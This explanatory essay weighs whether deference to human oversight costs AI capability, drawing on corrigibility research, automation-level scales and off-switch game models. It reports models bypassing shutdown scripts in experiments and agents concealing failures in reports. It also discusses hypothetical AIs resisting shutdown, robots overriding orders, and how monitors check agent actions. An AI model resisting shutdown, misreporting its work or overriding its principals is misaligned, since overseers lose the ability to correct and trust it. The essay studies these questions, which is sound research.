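# Does deference to human oversight cost capability? What research on levels of automation shows

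## What deference means and what it could cost

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let authorised people correct, stop or change it, without resisting or misleading them. It matters most for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. An agent that works alone for hours can do a lot of damage before anyone checks on it, so its developers want a reliable way to intervene. Researchers disagree about whether having one necessarily reduces the agent's performance.

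Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigibility" in 2014. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave it a technical meaning. The paper came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the first version, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. Under the 2015 definition, a corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should tend to repair it, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it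 creates must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues expected this to be difficult because a system that picks whichever actions best serve a goal will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running and keeps the goal. A shutdown or a change of goal therefore counts as a loss by the system's own measure. The researchers then listed the conditions a solution would have to meet in the simplified case of a shutdown button. The last was that the system should otherwise pursue its normal goal to the full, so undiminished performance was part of the problem from the beginning. They knew of no design that met all the conditions.

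### The claim and its rival

*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* presents a strong form of the claim that a corrigible system must be less capable. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The authors argue that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting round obstacles instead of giving up at the first one. A programmer's constraint is also an obstacle whenever it stands between the system and its objective, so the same thinking that finds a clever solution to an engineering problem also finds a way past the constraint. Developers could try to make an exception, so that the system suspends its problem-solving whenever someone corrects it, but the authors expect any such exception to be fragile. They conclude that an attempt to build something both very capable and very corrigible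 will probably break one property or both.

This is an argument about what training would tend to produce, chiefly in systems far beyond human ability. It supplies no estimate of the loss, and a small loss in present systems would be consistent with it. (A forum post, *Paying the corrigibility tax*, predicts a large one for nearer systems.)

Hudson (2025) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that deference need not cause any loss. In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must reach a target tile, and on the way it crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. An agent with an ordinary goal walks straight to the target and ignores any request. If the designer penalises ignoring requests, the agent first makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards shutting down, the agent loops back over the tile to provoke a request.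 Hudson instead scores each action by the reward the agent would expect if it could refuse the request, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent then does best by walking straight to the target and shutting down if asked.

Hudson proves that this construction works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before a request arrives. Within the formal model, then, deference does not have to reduce capability. The proof does not establish whether developers can train a large model into such an agent, and Hudson's experiments covered only small grids and instructions in a language model's prompt.

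The rival claim, which comes from research on automation, is that the cost depends on the task and on how authority passes between person and machine. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats human control and automation as two separate axes. He objects to treating them as opposite ends of one line, a habit that a well-known ten-level scale had encouraged. Airbags and pacemakers should have high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing should have low automation and high human control, because the point is for a person to do it. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends a high level of both.

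Both automation and human control can go too far. Boeing's designers left the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control system out of the pilots' manual and did not train pilots to override it. A train driver with unlimited control can take a curve too fast, so railways install systems that cap the speed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and emphasizes context. Shneiderman uses examples and design principles to show that high control and high automation can coexist, but he does not measure the downsides of either.

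### Disposition and arrangement

The two camps are partly talking about different things, corrigibility and oversight arrangements, and either can exist without the other. Corrigibility is a disposition of the system. An oversight arrangement is a set of rules about when the system must consult a person, what that person sees, and whose decision takes effect.

Suppose two agents each have 200 steps of file clean-up to do, at two seconds a step. The first would stop at once if anyone told it to, so it is fully corrigible, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If nobody intervenes, it finishes in under seven minutes, as fast as an agent less willing to stop. The second needs a person's approval before each step, and each approval takes thirty seconds, so the same job takes about an hour and three quarters. Yet the approval rule doesn't ensure that the second agent would obey an order to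 stop altogether, and it might disable the script that enforces the order.

Tests on models from 2025 suggest that this second case is plausible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

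Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence of anything alarming, which seems fair. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think that continuing would do harm, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. The result still matters for the present distinction because every model faced the same shutdown mechanism, and whether it worked depended on the model and on how the experimenters worded the instructions.

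Soares and colleagues had already warned against building a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a sufficiently clever one may find a gap its designers missed. They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

Most of the obvious drawbacks of deference come from the oversight arrangement rather than from the system's disposition to defer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that effective oversight can be expensive to set up and can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the use of limited human oversight as an allocation problem, separate from working out what people want. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent, so a system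 can have either without the other.

Deference is narrower than both. It means letting a person's decision override the machine's in a given case. A corrigible agent may disagree, and may even decline a task, as long as it does not obstruct the people entitled to stop it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar distinction. Its chapter *Being Broadly Safe* says that overseeability means not actively undermining people with proper authority when they act as a check, for instance by ordering a stop. It does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

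### Cost compared with what

A claim that oversight reduces performance is incomplete without a baseline. The baseline could be the same machine working unsupervised, the person working alone, or whichever of those two does better. Invented scores for two tasks, each out of 100 cases, show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

| | Machine alone | Person alone | Together | Against the machine | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
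|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 80 | 86 | −4 | +6 | −4 |
| Task B | 80 | 90 | 86 | +6 | −4 | −4 |

A developer who wants to know the capability tax, meaning the performance lost because a system is corrigible or supervised, needs the first comparison. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a diagnostic system needs the second. The third is the hardest to pass, and it tests whether combining human and system is worth the trouble. It slightly favors using one alone, because it assumes that someone knew beforehand which would do better.

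Even in a toy problem, the choice of measure can hide a loss. Thorstad examines work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid while remaining neutral between longer and shorter runs, so that they would have no incentive to delay their own shutdown. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button to extend it. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The neutral agent chooses the short run half the time. If the short run yields one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins.

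Cullen and colleagues score each run against the best possible result for a run of that length. By that score the neutral agent loses nothing, but it collects a quarter fewer coins than the ordinary agent. As more coins are placed beyond the button, the number lost grows without limit, although in this two-length example it stays below half of what the ordinary agent collects. They acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The missing coins are a real loss of capability, accepted in exchange for an agent that will not reliably act to postpone its own shutdown.

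When a person oversees a machine, accuracy can rise or fall, because the person may replace a wrong answer with a right one or the reverse. Work usually slows if the machine has to wait. Oversight also takes human attention, which wears out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. But oversight can also prevent losses when the machine is wrong.

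In the file clean-up, step-by-step approval of 200 steps takes 100 minutes of a person's time. If the agent would delete a folder in one run out of ten, the folder takes eight hours to rebuild, and the reviewer catches half of these deletions, approval saves an average of 24 minutes per run, far less than the 100 minutes it takes. It would break even only if the agent made the mistake in about two runs out of five. The result would be different for a folder that nobody could rebuild. These figures don't apply to corrigibility, because an agent that stops when told to, but doesn't wait for approval at each step, uses none of the 100 minutes.

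A capable machine may still be wrong often enough to make deference worthwhile. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) considers a case in which Claude, in the middle of a task, finds evidence that its client is running a large fraud. It tells Claude to keep a strong presumption in favour of expected behaviour, and to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action of its own. The reasons concern Claude's situation more than the quality of its reasoning. Claude often lacks context and may be unable to check a claim, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Claude can also repeat an error across many conversations. Anthropic expects to allow more independence as tools for verification and for sharing context improve, so the right amount of deference would change over time.

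Stopping can also do harm. The same document compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than abandon it halfway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than a finished one. An order to stop may therefore do little harm at one step of a job and a lot at the next, even if the agent obeys it perfectly.

### What older automation can and cannot teach

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators have for decades supervised machines that usually work, and researchers have studied how well they do it. Those studies bear on AI agents because the people who supervise agents have the same limits of attention and the same need for practice. Mitchell and colleagues start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared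 when the system needs help.

The analogy is weaker on the machine's side, because older automation had no aims and could not argue its case. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. It is harder when a system can consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a second system that has no button. An autopilot considers none of these things, so fifty years of research on autopilots tells us about ways to divide control between people and machines, but almost nothing about whether a machine will accept correction.

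Even there it needs some adjustment. According to Mitchell and colleagues, nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of why they acted or write reports that conceal a failure. They also hypothesize a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, later models may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage a closer look. If this hypothesis is right, results from cockpits will tend to overstate how well people can supervise agents. On the other hand, a reviewer can ask an agent what it plans to do next and why, which was not possible with the autopilots of Bainbridge's day.

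## Scales for dividing authority between people and machines

To compare oversight arrangements, researchers needed a way to record who decides what. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale, which has ten levels, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace current schemes for AI agents back to it through the levels of driving automation. The table paraphrases the scale's 2000 wording, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. Rows in italics mark where the person loses a power.

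| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Find the options, choose one and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose from the full list |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose from the short list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follow the recommendation or do something else |
| | *The person stops choosing* | |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person agrees | Approve or refuse |
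| | *The person stops approving* | |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Veto |
| | *The person stops vetoing* | |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report |
| | *Automatic reports stop* | |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | Read whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a reviewer goes to lunch for an hour, a level 5 machine waits and loses the hour, while a level 6 machine goes ahead once the time limit passes, even if it is about to make a mistake that the reviewer would have caught.

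From level 7 upward, the machine acts before anyone hears about it, so the person's power over the action stays the same and only their knowledge of it shrinks. The scale therefore measures control over an action at its lower levels and information about the action at its higher levels. It doesn't cover stopping a long job halfway or undoing it afterwards. It also doesn't record whether the machine would obey an order to stop, so it describes an oversight arrangement rather than corrigibility.

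### Levels within stages

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In this model, the ten levels in the table apply only to choosing an action.

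The heart monitor and drug pump at a hospital bed form a system with different levels of automation for four functions, so an average level would not describe any of them accurately. The monitor measures the heart rate without help, so information gathering is almost fully automatic. It also compares each reading with set limits and sounds an alarm, although a nurse may look at the trace and conclude that a loose wire caused it. The monitor does not recommend treatment, so the choice of action stays at level 1. Once the nurse has programmed the pump to deliver a drug over six hours, the pump does most of the work of delivering it.

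Designers have good reasons to set the levels separately. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by how it affects people's performance, and then by criteria such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of errors. A sensor that misreads once a day may do little harm if a nurse still picks the treatment, but the same error rate could kill someone if the machine picks the treatment itself.

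Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed a shorter scale in 1995, which Gawron also describes. It starts with no automation. Under "decision support" the machine makes suggestions, but the person decides and acts. Under "consensual AI" the machine decides and acts if the person agrees, and under "monitored AI" it does so unless the person vetoes the action. Under full automation the person has no role. The first four levels match levels 1, 4, 5 and 6 of the older scale fairly closely, and the fifth combines levels 7 and above. The scale therefore measures who makes the final decision about an action and leaves out what the machine reports afterwards.

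In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each function can be assigned to the person, the machine or both, which would allow 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, so any single scale has to pick a few and put them in order. Endsley and Kaber divide the choice of an action into two functions, whereas the stages Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000 divide the handling of information instead.

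Thirty people tried the 1999 scheme in a simulation. Performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This result doesn't fit a ladder of levels, which would suggest that sharing a function falls somewhere between giving it to the person and giving it to the machine.

### Ranking by level and stage together

Researchers who want a single ranking use the degree of automation, which combines stage and level. Automation counts as greater if its level is higher, if it applies to a later stage, or both. Suppose every stage uses the same ten levels, and a machine that automates one stage is written as (stage, level). Then (3, 6) ranks above (3, 4) because its level is higher, and above (2, 6) because its stage is later.

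The rule does not rank two machines when one has the higher level and the other works at the later stage. For example, one program analyses every chest scan and explains its findings only if a doctor asks, roughly (2, 8). Another leaves the scan to the doctor and then offers a shortlist of three treatments, (3, 3). A formula could force a ranking, but different formulas can give opposite results. Multiplying stage by level gives the scan reader 16 and the treatment list 9, while adding the level to ten times the stage gives them 28 and 33. Both formulas are consistent with the rule, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between them.

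The degree of automation is a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of systems but not others. A statement such as "people recover more slowly from failures as automation rises" has a clear meaning only for pairs that can be ranked.

### Scales for AI agents

The scales for AI agents keep the ladder but change what the rungs stand for. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each of their five levels after the role of the user. They illustrate them with one agent and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

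- An *operator* plans the work, and the agent helps when asked or offers suggestions, such as search terms.
- A *collaborator* edits a shared plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking over directly.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to do something consequential.
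- An *observer* can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

This scale measures how much user involvement the designer has built in. Feng and colleagues keep the model, its tools and its surroundings the same throughout their example, so they can treat autonomy as a choice separate from capability. Their top level is less extreme than Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, where the machine ignores the person, because the user is an observer who can still switch the system off.

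The term "approver" is easily confused with level 5 of the older scale. Feng and colleagues put the approver near the top of their scale because the agent seldom asks for approval. If an agent must consult its user before every action, they class its autonomy as low, however capable it is. The ten-level scale does not measure how often a machine asks, which greatly affects the effort needed to supervise it.

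The user roles don't measure how much an approval reduces risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval first. They note that the two carry similar risks if a simple approval is all the second one needs. Their proposed test of autonomy could also make an agent's level depend on its capability, which the scale is meant to exclude. The tester first runs the agent without a user, then adds more and more help until the agent passes a set share of the tasks. The help it needed determines its level, so two agents with identical rules for consulting the user could receive different levels just because one was better at the tasks.

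Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the levels of driving automation set by SAE, an engineering standards body, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Their version for AI agents starts with a system that can act only as its principal (whoever directs it) dictates. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, also treat it as a capacity. Feng and colleagues instead define it by how the designer means the agent to operate. A strong agent that has to ask before each step would score high if autonomy is a capacity and low under Feng and colleagues' definition, so evaluators who use the same word may be rating different things.

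Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. They use these four ratings to profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. Liu and colleagues score twelve dimensions of risk, including whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and how many systems it can reach. They also use Feng and colleagues' levels, but they place even an agent that acts only on command in their highest risk tier if its actions are irreversible.

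*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies a scale to tasks instead of machines. It lists over sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates current systems on each. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt.

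Anthropic has since applied these levels to its own research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records. Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

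That percentage measures who does the work, not how well anyone supervises it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power as separate quantities. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at first overlook this difference, taking the 26% to mean that companies increasingly hand over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. But at level 4 a person still approves the output, and later in the report they write that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

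Their own scheme guards against this mistake by separating doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They also point out that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. A level also doesn't show how much computing power an agent may use without permission, so they propose reporting that too.

All of these scales record who has the formal right to decide, which may differ from who actually decides. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people kept the right to choose, but experimenters had secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour. People chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence.

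### One coding agent, three arrangements

Suppose an online shop is charging some customers twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent reads code and logs, works out a cause, decides on a repair and carries it out. The whole job takes 60 commands. The programmer could supervise the agent in several ways.

| Stage | Approve every command | Approve the plan only | Run freely with automatic checks |
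|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Agent picks each file; programmer allows each read | Agent reads freely | Agent reads freely |
| Analysing it | Agent alone, unless the programmer asks for its diagnosis | Agent diagnoses; programmer reads the diagnosis in the plan | Agent alone |
| Choosing an action | Agent proposes one command at a time; programmer accepts or refuses | Programmer accepts or refuses the approach; agent picks the commands | Agent alone |
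| Carrying it out | Agent runs each command once the programmer accepts it | Agent runs everything | Agent runs whatever a checking program does not block |

The agent could make two mistakes. It could misdiagnose the cause, so that the repair will not work, and its forty-first command could delete the record of past orders. A programmer who approves every command can stop the deletion but may never notice the wrong diagnosis, because each edit looks reasonable by itself. A programmer who approves the plan can question the diagnosis but will miss the deletion if the plan does not mention it. The checking program will block the deletion if someone thought to forbid such commands. It cannot judge the diagnosis, although a good test of the finished repair might expose the error.

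How these arrangements rank from less oversight to more also depends on how oversight is measured. Suppose the programmer spends 20 seconds approving each of 60 commands, or five minutes approving the plan. Approving every command takes 20 minutes in total, four times as long as approving the plan, but the plan gets 15 times as much attention as any one command. If oversight is measured by the share of commands that a person or a program checks before they run, command approval and automatic checks both score 100%, and plan approval scores zero. Anyone who claims that more oversight reduces capability therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

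The degree of automation does not determine the order either. Command approval gives the programmer more say over gathering information and carrying out the repair, while plan approval gives more say over the analysis. Running freely gives the programmer the least say overall, but it can stop a deletion that plan approval would allow, because a program does the checking. Earl Wiener's 1987 scheme, which Gawron summarises, can represent this because it puts how much the computer monitors on one axis and how much it controls on another.

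Anthropic's supervision of its own agents has elements of the right-hand column. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checks actions before they run, and that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions in August 2026. Other monitors read transcripts afterwards and flag roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Nearly all of this activity would count as level 7 or above on the ten-level scale, which has no level for a second machine that can block the first.

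The user roles fit the example only loosely. An agent that asks before each command has low autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition, but it does all the planning, which a user in their operator role would do. Under plan approval, the programmer starts much like a consultant and ends as an observer.

### The case against levels

Critics doubted such schemes long before coding agents existed. In 1951, Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, so that designers could divide tasks between them. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods mocked this approach as "abracadabra". They objected that automating part of a task changes the remaining work and creates new work, such as keeping track of what the machine is doing, which designers can't predict from a list of strengths. They thought designers should ask how people and machines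 can work as a team.

Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted much of this in 2000. They wrote that automation changes what people do and can require new coordination from them, so they made its effects on human performance the main test of a design. Designers can apply that test only if they know the effects. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning recall a 1985 warning that the large body of human performance data needed for this did not exist and probably never would, and they think the warning still holds.

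Some airlines recognise three levels of automation: flying by hand, using the autopilot with short-term guidance, and letting the flight management computer steer for hours. In 2013 a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that several airlines had begun by ranking rigid levels in a simple hierarchy, but later concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can independently select the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight management computer and the flight director (which displays the manoeuvre to fly). Four features that are each on or off would give 16 combinations, and many pairs of combinations, such as the autopilot alone and the automatic throttle alone, have no obvious order. These airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

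One answer is to give each feature or stage its own scale, as the 2000 model does. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the more scales there are, the more each system becomes a special case, and the less anyone can predict about a new system from its levels. This matters little to someone who only wants to describe an arrangement accurately, but it removes most of the scales' value for a designer who hoped to use them to predict how operators will perform.

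Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their paper in reply to Kaber's defense of levels of automation. By their account, Kaber admits that individual experiments have given conflicting results, but finds levels convenient and thinks designers should keep them until something better exists. Kaber would rather make the levels more detailed, and cites SAE's adoption of driving levels as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that more detail will not fix a faulty concept, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory whose predictions fail. They allow that levels may predict performance in simple settings. The two sides interpret the experimental evidence differently, including a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

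Experience in industry is also mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning observe that the SAE levels exclude automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both control a car's motion. At a 2014 workshop for petroleum engineers, a speaker whose technical group had spent several meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

Kaber's defence of levels is more convincing when they are treated as a vocabulary than as a theory. A bank that wants a person to agree before any large payment is made needs to distinguish level 5 from level 6, and the old scale lets it state that difference in a sentence. But the bank cannot tell from the level number how many bad payments its staff will catch or how many good ones they will delay.

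## The mathematics of obeying, asking and overriding

Mathematical models of deference include the error rates that levels of automation leave out. Many of these models start from the game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot tries to get a person what she wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering one action. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off. Both receive the same payoff, which is the value of the outcome to her.

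Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the expected loss she prevents.

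Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person never errs, waiting for their decision is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is almost sure the action is good.

People do err, so let her make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses the same model of human error.) Waiting then yields

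0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which beats 2 as long as e is below 0.4. Now let the robot be better informed, so that the action is good with probability 0.95. Acting yields 9, waiting yields 9.5 − 10e, and waiting pays only if e is below 0.05. A reviewer who is wrong one time in ten raises the first robot's result from 2 to 5 and lowers the second's from 9 to 8.5.

How much the robot loses by deferring therefore depends on both parties' error rates. In this example, a good action gains exactly as much as a bad one loses, so deferring is better if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, the second robot should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. If it loses 1,000, acting unasked is worse than doing nothing, and waiting is better than doing nothing only if the person errs less than about 16% of the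 time.

### Which mistakes people make

A fixed error rate may be too pessimistic, because people often take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person whose mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive. With one setting of their curve, she misjudges an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 50 almost never. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

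σ² × R − |μ| × C

where μ is the value the robot expects, σ² is the variance of its belief, C is the chance that she overrules its best guess, and R measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections came at random, like lightning. The first is what it gains because they don't.

The formula explains why a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. The car is nearly certain of what it should do, so σ² is small, and the toddler's use of the switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving, so R is small too. For a robot that is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs.

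Later work reaches similar conclusions with fewer assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon had machine-learning models infer a person's tastes from choices between risotto recipes. They too found that a robot serving an error-prone person has no reason to defer once it is certain what she wants.

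For any given task, it is an open question which pattern of error applies to people supervising AI agents. A reviewer who cannot follow the code may be no better at spotting a disastrous command than a trivial one, in which case the fixed rate e describes her errors better than the curve does.

### The price of added doubt

Designers could make a robot more willing to defer by making it more uncertain about what the person wants than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this makes the robot less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess uncertainty was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what the person wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose.

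A designer who makes the robot's beliefs less accurate also makes it less capable. In the model, a robot with accurate doubts loses no capability by deferring, because it waits only when waiting helps.

The model also assumes that asking has no downside, but the benefit of asking can be so small that any realistic downside would cancel it. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) goes through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking it without asking yields 10 on average and asking first yields 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking yields 40 and asking yields 40.5, so asking would be the worse choice if the interruption took even one point away from Alice.

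Neth adds that Rob might mishear the answer. With the second range, he should book without asking if he would mishear it more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also objects that the proof assumes an agent that always values free information, which isn't true under some decision rules. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. This objection affects whether a real system would defer at all, rather than how much capability it would lose by deferring.

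The off-switch game also doesn't separate corrigibility from the approval rule. In the game, acting at once and disabling the off switch are the same choice, so an agent can't act without asking and still leave its switch alone. Large losses from waiting are therefore an argument only against the approval rule.

### Obeying orders

The person in the off-switch game can only approve or refuse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lets her give an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. She knows what she values but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot has to work out her values from her orders.

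"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra value it is expected to produce compared with a robot that always follows orders. A robot that follows nine orders out of ten, and gains 20 points of value by overriding the tenth, has an obedience of 0.9 and an autonomy advantage of 2 points per order.

A robot must sometimes disobey to do better than an obedient one, since following an order yields exactly what the order is worth. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it sometimes disobeys unless the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. As it learns her values, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best choice. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding her,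 but the gain takes longer because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

This proof that unconditional obedience gives worse results assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. A travel assistant might compare flights by price and duration alone and assume that everyone wants less of both. A customer who uses a wheelchair orders a three-hour flight for £140 because the two-hour flight for £100 has no step-free boarding. Her choice is worse on both price and duration, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the cheaper flight, which she can't board.

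Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with ten actions and ten features that the person might care about. When the robot's model left out some of the features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning it would have done better to obey. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. They gave the robot more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeyed more, and it still eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

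A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In one version, it obeys all of its first ten orders and checks whether its own method, given each order alone, would have chosen the same action. With a complete model, the order and the robot's choice should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot infers that something is missing and keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

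### When the machine has finished learning

If a robot defers because it has more to learn, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. MIRI raised this objection, calling it "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The essay's example is an AI whose developers meant it to serve human preferences, but which instead wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While the AI doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to let people switch it off, because whatever they go on to make will at least be the right colour. But it would do better to find out the colour first and then make the paperclips. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned anything.

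The worked example shows the same effect on a small scale. As the robot's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and then 0.99, the highest reviewer error rate it will tolerate falls from 40% to 5% and then 1%. If its confidence is justified, ignoring a reviewer whose error rate is above that limit does no harm. But if the robot is 99% confident and right only 60% of the time, and its reviewer errs 10% of the time, it calculates that acting yields 9.8 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. At its actual accuracy, acting yields 2 and waiting 5.

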